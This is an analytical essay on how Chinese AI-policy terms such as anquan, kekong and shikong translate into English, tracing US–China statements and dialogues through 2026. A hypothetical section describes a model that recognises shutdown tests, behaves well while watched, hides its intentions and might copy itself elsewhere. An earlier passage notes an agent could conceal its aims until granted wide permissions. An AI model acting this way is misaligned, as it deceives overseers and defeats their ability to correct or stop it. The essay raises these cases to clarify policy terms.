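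He proposes that each agent should have defined permissions. It might answer simple queries freely but face strict limits when it handles money or private data. The system should record everything the agent does, including how it reaches decisions, which tools it uses and how its memory changes. The agent's owners should start it on easy, low-risk tasks and extend its authority as they come to trust it. Users can also tell an agent to propose a plan without carrying it out, and make the final decision themselves.

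Suppose a family asks such an agent to arrange a holiday. It can look up train times without asking, but it must show them the hotel bill before paying. If it books the wrong city, the log should show whether it misread the request or relied on a faulty website. Wu doesn't mention the Party's rule or foreign chips, although he wants regulations to set limits on permissions and access to users' data. His "control" is close to what an American engineer would mean by the word, and much easier to check than Xi's.

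It also has limits that matter for more capable systems. A log may show who was to blame only after the money is gone. Gradual authorisation works if good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones, but an agent that hides its aims could behave perfectly until it had the permissions it needed.

### The English terms are no more exact

English speakers often use "human control", "human oversight" and "human in the loop" interchangeably, and so do others. Diario Correo's *Xi Jinping pide a Trump cooperar para mantener la IA bajo control* (2026), a Peruvian report based on Xinhua, used both *control humano* and *supervisión humana* for the one point Xi made about AI when he met Trump in November 2026.

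In the European Union's AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems includes being able to override the system or interrupt it with a stop button. A European lawyer may therefore use "oversight" to mean what a Chinese engineer means by kekong. In ordinary English, "oversight" sounds weaker than "control", since a person can oversee something without being able to change it.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a system can't act until a person approves, but that person may have very little control. For example, a bank clerk who clicks "approve" on 500 AI loan decisions a day is in the loop, but she has no time to read them. An engineer who monitors an automated metro line doesn't approve anything, but he can stop every train with an emergency switch. People often call this being "on the loop", a term that few outside the field know.

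"Human control" also doesn't specify what humans control. China Daily's *Two key principles for AI era* (2026) reports that Liu Hua, who heads the China office of the UN's intellectual property agency, said in April 2026 that humans should remain in control "when it comes to decision-making". That could cover any decision, from choosing a restaurant to launching a missile, whereas the 2024 nuclear commitment covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

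### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model entirely on Chinese chips. The model gives acceptable answers about Chinese politics and refuses the questions it should refuse. When the company's testers check whether it would resist a shutdown, the model recognises the test, behaves well and hides what it would do outside the laboratory.

The model is kekong in the sense of independence, because no foreign government can cut off the chips. It is also kekong for the authorities, because it gives the answers they want. But it isn't kekong in the sense of the 2021 norms, because the testers can't effectively oversee it. They may still have a working switch, but they don't know when they would need it, or whether the model would have copied itself elsewhere by then.

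The model could be deceiving the censors as well, but they have a better chance of finding out. Millions of people use a popular chatbot, and if it started praising multi-party elections, somebody would soon post a screenshot. But a hidden readiness to resist a shutdown might show only once. Wu's gradual authorisation could make this problem worse, because it would give wider permissions to a model with a spotless record.

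A Chinese official could sincerely call this model anquan kekong. An American who read "secure and controllable" in translation might take it as an assurance that humans could stop the model, which nobody has established. The opposite misunderstanding is also possible. An American model trained on Nvidia chips might be completely open with its testers, stop whenever they told it to, and answer questions freely about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Its developers would call it controllable, but a Chinese regulator could disagree because the model depends on foreign chips and discusses a politically forbidden subject.

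## Working out which risk a Chinese statement means

When a passage contains anquan, shikong or kekong, the rest of the document often helps show which risk is meant. A reader can check who issued the text, what appears beside the term, which harms the text names, what measure follows, and which office has to act.

### What each question can show

Officials tend to write about the dangers their own office deals with. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, catches spies and protects political security, so when its minister writes about AI anquan, he probably doesn't mainly mean badly built models. But a writer's office doesn't always show which risk he means. Weng Chunlu studies national security policy at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) uses AI anquan for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, not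 the subversion a reader might expect him to write about, and recommends planning for the worst case and building in backups.

Scientists' statements are harder to interpret than ministries'. Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that scientists generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message when told to. They can speak much more freely where the leadership has no clear opinion yet. Most of the remarks Logogram collects were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners.

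Drafters tend to group related subjects, so the words around a phrase can help show which risk it means. If AI anquan appears between food and workplace accidents, it probably relates to accidents. Some lists are too mixed to help. In January 2026 Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, listed model defects, misuse and "ideological infiltration" together as new challenges in a report on a cybersecurity conference. "National security" is also an unreliable clue, because it can cover more than spying. Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations in Shanghai, argued in February 2025 that national security planning should include existential risks from AI, according to a summary of his essay in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the organisation Concordia AI.

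The harms a text names are the best evidence of which risk it is about. A text that mentions pathogens or stolen state secrets needs little interpretation. According to Logogram, Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, uses 滥用 (lanyong) for deliberate misuse and 误用 (wuyong, literally "mistaken use") for accidents. Alarming words can mislead out of context. When Zhang said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, he was talking about how difficult neural networks are to control, not describing a catastrophe. A text, especially a short one, may also leave out a harm that its author takes seriously.

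The measures a statement describes are evidence of which risk it means, because a measure works against some dangers and not others. For example, a keyword filter won't stop an agent from copying itself to other computers, and an emergency switch won't undo the theft of a secret. But one measure can serve several purposes. In April 2025 Alibaba described how it fine-tunes its models and has testers attack them, much as a Western company would. AI Safety in China found that this work was mostly about complying with Chinese rules, and that Alibaba's account didn't cover catastrophic risks.

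The office given a task is a clue to which risk is meant, because offices usually get tasks that suit their existing work. Until 2023 the most important Chinese rules on AI came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which mainly worries about online content. Its name is a weaker clue now. According to Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, the leadership asked the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, to coordinate AI policy because it didn't want to leave the subject mainly to a content regulator. Sheehan relies partly on hearsay and isn't sure how the arrangement works. He has also heard that the planners increasingly worry about jobs, so a task for them might have nothing to do with misaligned AI, misuse or political security. Often a Chinese sentence names no office because it leaves out its subject, and official translators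 then supply "we".

The following four passages are increasingly common in English discussions of Chinese AI policy.

| Passage | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the Party's Third Plenum, July 2024 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (official) |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | 前所未遇风险挑战 | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
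| Article by the Minister of State Security, September 2026 | 人工智能安全风险防治体系 | "system to prevent and control risks related to artificial intelligence" (China Daily) |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | 确保安全可控 | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" (official) |

### The Third Plenum's line on oversight

Knowing that the Party's Central Committee issued the line doesn't narrow its meaning, because the committee has authority over everything from farming to missiles. The official English translation of the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) is more authoritative than most, because the Party's own institute for history and literature produced it.

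The line comes at the end of item 51, on public anquan. In a bilingual edition of the resolution, the translators rendered the word in this item as "safety" for workplaces, food and medicines, but as "security" in the heading and in "cybersecurity". For biological dangers they used both, "biosafety and biosecurity". For AI they chose "safety", although "cybersecurity" is in the same sentence. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) discusses the same line but uses "Security" in its English title.

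Item 40 of the resolution is a better guide to what "anquan" means here than either translation. It covers internet governance, and it calls for better ways of "developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" soon after a sentence on managing online public opinion. Because item 40 already covers what chatbots say, the line on AI anquan eleven items later is less likely to be mainly about censorship, although it could include it.

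The other questions don't help much. The line doesn't specify a harm or an office, and an oversight system would suit almost any danger. The economists Zhang and Li even expect the system to remove institutional obstacles to growth. The line shows only that the Party sees AI as a possible public danger that someone should supervise. It could refer to misalignment, misuse or threats to political security, and we can't rank them with this procedure.

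### The Politburo session

At the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, held on 25 April 2025, Xi said that AI brings opportunities that are 前所未有 (qiansuo weiyou, "never before existing") and risks that are 前所未遇 (qiansuo weiyu, "never before encountered"). Zhang Xin quotes the sentence in an opinion article for Huanqiu. The English translation uses "unprecedented" for both terms. AI Safety in China believes this was the first time the Chinese government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI, and sees it as a possible sign of growing concern.

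The official account of the session doesn't make clear what the concern was about. It mentions neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an expert in computer vision who has rarely discussed large models in public. The only danger the session clearly covered was dependence on foreign suppliers, since Xi called for a zizhu kekong ("independent and controllable") system of hardware and software.

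The best clue to the risk is the proposed measure. Xi wanted systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". AI Safety in China calls this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document, but Xi did not specify the danger. The 2024 resolution uses much the same vocabulary for epidemics, with disease monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so the drafters seem to have borrowed it from emergency management. This vocabulary fits anything that happens suddenly and spreads, such as an escaped agent, an AI-assisted cyberattack or a wave of faked videos, but is a poor fit for a chatbot's single wrong answer about Party history.

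In his article, the Chinese commentator Zhang Xin lists the risks as biased algorithms, misused data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost jobs and ethical failures, "and even" technology that is shikong (out of control). Loss of control is therefore a possible meaning, as are misuse and political security, but nothing in the text makes one more likely than the others.

### The Minister of State Security

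Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an article on AI anquan in the magazine China Cyberspace on 13 September 2026. The procedure works much better here because he names harms in detail. The Chinese financial site JRJ reproduces his list of six risks. The first is political security, where Chen warns that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The second is cyberattacks, for which he gives two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples. The other four are espionage and leaks, technology restrictions by countries he doesn't name, strain on how society is governed, and AI in war.

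Chen clearly means political security, misuse and dependence on foreign technology. None of the six headings is about AI that escapes human direction. The closest remarks in the list are about open-source agents, nicknamed "lobsters", which an outsider could hijack to control a user's device, and automated decisions that are hard to hold anyone responsible for. The agents are a security problem in the engineers' sense, since somebody attacks them. Chen may also mean misalignment as a minor concern, but the text does not say so.

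Chen's measures support this reading, but they are broad. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao lists Party leadership, early warning, research on chips, international cooperation and a platform for supervising AI anquan. It doesn't report which office would run the platform. The platform's Chinese name repeats the words for "AI anquan supervision" from the 2024 resolution, but one minister's use of a common phrase two years later is weak evidence that the Central Committee meant political security in the resolution.

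English readers received quite different versions of the article. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) has a subheading about technology moving faster than the law, which is part of Chen's fifth risk. China Daily also omits anquan from the name of the system he wants, so its readers see neither "safety" nor "security". The translator David Cowhig began his summary with threats to ideological and national security.

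Chen doesn't always emphasise the same danger, either. In a long article for the Party's theory journal in April 2026, he discussed AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, where armies had used it to recognise targets and support decisions. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) concludes that the war had increased Beijing's sense of urgency about military AI. A reader who knew only that Chen wrote a text could therefore guess that it was about threats from enemies, but not whether those threats were propaganda or military attacks.

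### Xi in Shanghai

In his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi uses anquan nine times. The official English translates six as "security" or "secure" and replaces one with a pronoun. Only two passages contain "safe" or "safety", and both also contain "secure" or "security". An unofficial translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), differs. Where Xi asks how to guarantee anquan when algorithms take part in decisions, the official version has "security" and the unofficial one has "safety". "Safety" seems better here because the question doesn't involve an attacker.

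Misuse is clearly one of the dangers Xi means, since he calls on countries to prevent 滥用恶用 (lanyong eyong), "abuses and malicious use". He also mentions 内生 (neisheng, "inherent") and 衍生 (yansheng, "derivative") risks, which look like references to two of the risk categories in Framework 2.0. The official English version of the speech translates yansheng as "secondary", which hides the connection. If the reference is deliberate, Xi's "inherent" risks include faults in the models themselves.

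Xi also wants AI to stay under human control, and near the end he calls for better measures to 防范失控 (fangfan shikong), "forestall loss of control". He clearly means loss of control in the broad Chinese sense, which includes AI that people can't manage. The procedure can't determine whether he was thinking of the narrow English sense. The monitoring and emergency systems are nearly the same as in 2025, and he doesn't assign the work to a particular office.

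Xi may mean political security, but he does not name it. The nearest he comes is a warning that AI should not damage the distinctiveness of national cultures. He also uses anquan diplomatically when, directly after the sentence on human control, he asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American export controls. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote about the speech for Beijing Review, and the university's summary of his article mentions data security, cyber risks and the development gap, but not loss of control, the danger that interests foreigners.

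### Hearing misaligned AI everywhere

In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against developing superhuman AI, collected encouraging Chinese statements. The first item is Xi's Shanghai speech, in which MIRI says he "warned that AI could escape human control". The quotations are accurate, but the Chinese is vaguer than MIRI's summary. Literally, Xi said that the faster AI technology develops, the more promptly measures to prevent shikong must improve. Shikong has no subject here, so it could refer to AI systems or to the development of the technology as a whole. The clauses MIRI leaves out, about the direction of development and the precision of regulation, slightly favour the second reading, while the sentence on human control favours the first. MIRI's summary is therefore defensible,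 as long as nobody takes it to mean that Xi was describing a rogue superintelligence. MIRI also ends its other quotation just before the complaint about national security, so its readers don't see how quickly Xi moved from human control to rivalry with Washington.

A second item concerns China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. MIRI quotes its support for an international body to coordinate work on AI "development, security, and governance", and then a 2025 call for a "safety governance framework". Both "security" and "safety" translate anquan, so the change of word is not evidence that China's concern had shifted. MIRI also quotes a line about using AI to "prevent AI risks". The initiative's Chinese text, as CAICT quotes it in a 2024 report, connects preventing risk with making AI more anquan, reliable, controllable and fair, so the risks would include an algorithm that unfairly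 refuses loans. The item is good evidence that China wanted a body under the United Nations, but weak evidence that it wanted one because of misaligned AI.

Other items on MIRI's list are stronger evidence because they name the harm. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Neither speaks for the government, but Zhang Jun did as China's ambassador to the United Nations. In 2023 he called for preventing both "risks beyond human control" and killing by autonomous machines. His statement is probably MIRI's best official evidence.

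The newsletter AI Safety in China is usually careful, but it reads an essay that Chen published in April 2025 too hopefully. Chen wanted technologies to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", in the newsletter's translation, and the newsletter takes this slogan as a sign of concern about loss of control. But the same passage accuses advanced countries of maliciously holding others back, so "controllable" might just as well mean independent of those countries.

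### Hearing censorship everywhere

The opposite error usually begins with a correct reading of one text. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Chen's September article showed that Beijing treats AI anquan as a matter of confrontation, not a shared human mission. He took it to mean that China would never compromise on political security for an international agreement. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, relayed his remarks.

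Gao describes Chen's priorities well, but Chen is only one minister, and his job is to look for enemies. Few people would treat a speech by the head of the FBI as the whole of American AI policy. Chen also asked for more international cooperation. World Journal calls his article Beijing's highest-level and most detailed account of AI's dangers so far. It may be the most detailed, but it isn't the highest-level, because Xi outranks Chen and had raised human control alongside misuse two months earlier.

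Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, offers a more careful version of this view in his piece with Arcesati in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. From four translated Chinese documents, he concluded in 2023 that managing risks, particularly threats to "regime integrity" such as undesirable content, was a first priority in China. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, and the tests that companies must pass still support it. But readers err when they apply it to every later use of *anquan*, as some critics did with the company commitments of December 2024. Weng's article on an AI Chernobyl, for instance, would make little sense if read as a call for censorship.

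### When the text gives no answer

Knowing which risks Chinese policy specialists usually worry about would help in interpreting a passage like the Third Plenum's line. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen such specialists, who advise regulators and companies, to rank a list of risks by how much each concerned them over the next decade. Jobs ranked sixth of seven in 2024 but second in 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk.

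Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific" and warns that the participants may not have ranked the risks as they really saw them. The surveys also measured what people worry about, not what they mean by anquan, so a study that coded the word's use across hundreds of documents would be better evidence. Still, the results give some reason to doubt both the habit of reading an unexplained "AI anquan risk" as censorship and the habit of reading it as misaligned AI. Misinformation matters to the censors, but unemployment fits neither reading, and a foreigner who is sure that one of the two must be right may not have considered it.

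## US–China statements on AI in two languages

Washington and Beijing have each published accounts of their talks on AI since 2023. When a Chinese sentence leaves open which risk its author means, the American account of the same meeting can sometimes help. The two accounts often differ, more often because one government deliberately chose a different word or reported something the other left out than because of the word anquan or a careless interpreter.

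### From Bletchley to Busan

In November 2023 China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The signatories warned of "safety risks" from the most capable AI models. The Chinese press called the event the 人工智能安全峰会 (rengong zhineng anquan fenghui), "AI anquan summit". Anquan can also mean "security", so a Chinese reader could have taken the risks to include hackers or subversion. The declaration names "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", which it connects with alignment, so readers of a translation that uses anquan for "safety" will still learn that the text covers both misuse and misalignment. The declaration also mentions disinformation, the closest it comes to political security.

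Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. According to the White House, they wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety". Beijing's list of results includes an "intergovernmental dialogue on AI" (人工智能政府间对话, rengong zhineng zhengfujian duihua) but doesn't give its purpose.

The dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government used its own formula for what AI should be. The Americans stressed that it should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", the phrase from their UN resolution. The Chinese wanted it to be 有益、安全、公平 (youyi, anquan, gongping), "beneficial, safe and fair". Anquan is the only term that obviously overlaps with the American formula. "Fair" could refer to biased algorithms, but Chinese diplomats also use it about access to technology.

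Each government also reported only its own complaint. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had objected to American 限制打压 (xianzhi daya), "restrictions and suppression", in AI. Better translation would not have removed this difference, since both complaints are clear in either language.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this commitment, and Beijing included it in its own account, using 人类控制 (renlei kongzhi) for "human control". The two versions match because the sentence specifies one decision that humans must control. Both leave open whether a general could rely on an AI system's advice before deciding.

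Trump's meeting with Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 added little. In Beijing's account, Xi named AI among several fields where cooperation looked promising. The White House's fact sheet covered soybeans, rare earths, fentanyl and other trade matters but omitted Xi's remark.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and would start a government dialogue, the South China Morning Post reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a set of trade deals for American workers, farmers and industry, so it offers little to compare with the AI terms in Guo's answer.

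The statements do show that the two governments can use the same phrase. The White House wrote that the countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Chinese officials use the same phrase, 建设性战略稳定关系 (jianshexing zhanlüe wending guanxi). But the two sides list different principles for the relationship. The White House based it on "fairness and reciprocity", and Guo later put "respect" before those two.

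Chinese and American specialists differed on the value of the new dialogue. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said that the summit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, described the promise of the new channels as "uncertain". In July, officials were planning to hold the talks before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

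### September 2026: one dialogue with two names

The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentioned AI only in its last sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

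On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry called this the 首次对话 (shouci duihua), "first dialogue", on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese news site iFeng carried the statement as *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) translated it accurately, but a reader who saw only the headline would think there had been no earlier talks, although in 2024 the Foreign Ministry had called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of the intergovernmental dialogue. The ministries can both be right, because the Commerce Ministry was counting only talks held by trade negotiators.

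Xi and Trump met at the White House that morning. In Xinhua's Chinese account, carried by the financial news site Yicai as *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent AI from being 滥用恶用 (lanyong eyong). The Foreign Ministry's English version uses "misuse and abuse", while ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes him as saying "misuse or malicious use". The difference is harmless because both English versions clearly refer to what people do with AI.

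The sentence on human control loses more in English. In the Chinese, Xi wants to preserve humans' 管控 (guankong) over AI technology. Guankong combines "manage" and "control", and it doesn't have to imply the ability to shut something off. Xi used it again in November, when he said that the two countries should constructively guankong the disagreements they couldn't yet resolve. When he spoke about AI in November, he used the plainer word 控制 (kongzhi), which is closer to what an engineer means by control. English translators can reasonably write "human control" for both, so English readers wouldn't notice the change. The change isn't enough to infer a new policy, because a speechwriter may have preferred one word to the other for no particular reason.

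The White House published a fact sheet on the results on 25 September, and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released an English text the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes both.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | The countries agree on its "establishment" |
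| What it is about | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts match almost sentence for sentence, so officials had probably agreed a common draft. The main difference is that the Chinese government's English text has "AI" wherever the American text has "SI" (super intelligence). Somebody in Beijing decided not to use "SI". The difference can't be a translation error, because both governments were writing in English and Chinese officials know the term.

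Beijing had good reasons not to translate Trump's "super intelligence" literally. 張, writing for the Hong Kong news site HK01, did so with 超級智能 (chaoji zhineng), which Chinese researchers also use for a machine far more capable than any human. If the State Council had used this term in Chinese, readers might have thought the dialogue was only about future machines, or that the government now considered ordinary chatbots superintelligent. China's laws and standards all use 人工智能 (rengong zhineng), "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials may also have been reluctant to adopt a name Trump had recently invented out of dislike for the word "AI".

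A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) summarises the Chinese version of the outcome, which accordingly has a channel for 人工智能相关事件 (rengong zhineng xiangguan shijian), "AI-related incidents". The caption uses 惠益 (huiyi) for "benefits", whereas Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting uses 收益 (shouyi). English readers would see "benefits" for both, but shouyi often refers to financial returns. Huiyi is more typical of treaties, such as the UN convention on biodiversity, under which countries share the benefits from genetic resources. The change may be a small sign that diplomats had worked on the text.

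In Xinhua's Chinese account, Trump told Xi that 人工智能 ("AI") concerns the future of humanity. He may have said "AI" out of habit, or he may have said "super intelligence" and the interpreter or Xinhua changed it.

News reports introduced further differences. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the result an "AI safety channel" in its headline, although neither government used "safety" in its sentence about the channel. Beijing's sentence did not use "security" either, so its wording does not show which of the two Beijing meant.

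### What Beijing conceded about "super intelligence"

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, attributed the dialogue's name to the White House. By contrast, Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Stan may have been following an American account, but the name doesn't appear in the Chinese government's summary of what the two sides agreed.

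China's Foreign Ministry replied that it respected the US wording. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, which may be another translation of the same Chinese remark. Either way, Beijing accepted that the Americans could use their own name in their own documents. By not objecting, it also accepted, at least tacitly, that "SI Dialogue" and "AI Dialogue" are the same thing. This makes it hard for a Chinese official to refuse an American message about an "SI incident" on the grounds that China has a channel only for AI.

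Beijing did not promise to use the name, however, and it did not accept any definition of "super intelligence". Respecting a name is different from adopting it, and the two countries have relied on this kind of distinction before. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. American officials have insisted ever since that they acknowledged the position without endorsing it, although the Chinese text uses 承认 (chengren), which can also mean "recognise". By saying "respects", Beijing committed itself to even less, because the Foreign Ministry was talking only about the name.

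A dispute could still arise if somebody reads "SI" in its older sense, which is easy to do. An article by VOA, which the US government funds, uses "SI" for the AI that armies already have, then quotes Alexandr Wang's warning about superintelligence in the older sense. An American lawyer who wanted to keep an embarrassing accident out of the new channel could argue that an ordinary chatbot isn't "super intelligence". A Chinese lawyer couldn't make that argument from the phrase "AI incidents", although neither text defines an incident.

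After September, Chinese officials continued to say "AI". On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a report by Xinhua's Japanese service. This was the general description that Beijing had used since 2023, rather than either of the names from two days earlier. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department. The exchange appears in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, on the financial site Wallstreetcn.

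Her answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry was not running the dialogue, which fits the Commerce Ministry's account of talks inside the trade mechanism. Trade negotiators have no special reason to focus on either censorship or misaligned AI, so the office in charge doesn't show which risks Beijing wanted to discuss.

Bessent was more specific about American aims. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, in a speech on 10 November, he expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology and to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Testing could cover misaligned models as well as models that help criminals. A misunderstanding between governments is a separate danger, because it could start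 a crisis even if every AI system worked as intended.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

According to UDN's Chinese text, Xi warned in Shenzhen of 安全風險 (anquan fengxian) and wanted AI to remain 人類控制之下 (renlei kongzhi zhi xia), "under human control". The two official English versions differ mainly in how they translate 安全風險, which is "safety risks" in one and "security risks" in the other.

Unlike English, some European languages let translators avoid choosing between "safety" and "security". The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated Xi's line, and ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*, a Dutch news agency report, uses *veiligheidsrisico's*. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* calls the same risks *bezpečnostní*. Both words can refer to safety or security, so Dutch and Czech readers got a sentence about as ambiguous as the Chinese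 one.

Translation into Chinese can also make the leaders seem closer than they were. After the meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for the sake of safety and would work on reasonable rules. In UDN's Chinese version, Trump wants regulation for anquan reasons, a few lines after Xi has warned of anquan risks. The shared word is weak evidence that both men meant the same problem, because a translator would have written anquan whether Trump was thinking of rogue agents, hackers or Chinese spies.

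Xi's published line doesn't mention rules either. According to VOA, Trump said during the same trip that he opposed any "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. His "control" means governments restricting the technology, whereas Xi's "human control" means people directing it. The presidents could therefore look like opponents in a collection of statements containing the word "control" and like allies in a collection of statements about anquan.

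#### The agreement on military decisions

The biggest claim about Shenzhen was the one Bessent made on CNBC, about human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at some length, and his versions differ from one another:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
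- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If a warship's AI system detects an incoming missile and shoots it down before the crew can react, that breaks the rule on "any" decision because no human was involved. It probably doesn't break the other two rules, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. Bessent was speaking English to an English-speaking interviewer, so his wording was not the result of translation.

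Bessent said that humans should be "involved", but headline writers changed his wording. In VOA's headline the leaders agreed on "human control", in Rediff's humans "will always control AI", and TechRadar's was *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who receives a copy of every order is involved in some sense but may not control anything. "Control" comes from Xi's sentence, which isn't about the military, so the headlines mixed what Bessent claimed with what Xi had said.

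Chinese readers got a similar mixture. In the body of an article, 張 translates Bessent's words closely, saying that humans must 參與 (canyu, "take part in") military decisions that 超級智能 (chaoji zhineng, "superintelligence") makes. The headline refers to any military decision that involves "AI technology", which is much wider because it includes decisions where an AI system only sorts the photographs a general relies on.

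China's Foreign Ministry mentioned no limits on military AI in its account of the meeting, as Centrum.cz points out, and VOA found no written statement that included the agreement. This doesn't prove that Bessent made it up, because one government sometimes reports a real agreement before the other does. In September, for example, Beijing revealed that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises, and by November they were working to finish it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

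Beijing's silence still matters because both governments published the commitment Xi made on nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024. A rule on all major military operations would be a larger commitment, so one would expect Beijing to publish that too if Xi had clearly made it. Xi may have repeated his general line about human control, which Bessent then applied to military operations, or he may have agreed to the rule and the Chinese military objected to putting it in writing. The public texts don't show which explanation is correct.

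Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, which makes it less likely that they reached a detailed agreement. He was explaining what he meant by a minimum of limits on AI, not talking specifically about the military. But if the presidents didn't define those limits, they probably didn't spend long on what makes a military action "major" either. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

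Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### The round planned for November

It is unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the talks within the trade mechanism. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date. On 24 November, Caixin still described the talks as due that month. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the talks had taken place.

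The officials may have met without announcing it, or the meeting may have been delayed. Officials could then make use of the small difference between "by November" and "in November". Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen, so an American official who wanted to claim success could call that the exchange promised "by November", and a Chinese official could say the same of "in November". But it would be odd to count a few minutes at a summit as a round of the dialogue that Bessent had described. UDN gives a looser deadline, the fourth quarter, which runs until the end of December.

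In the Caixin opinion piece, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's plan to share methods for testing models before release. If the two delegations discuss this, they will have to specify which tests they mean, because China's required anquan tests mostly concern content.

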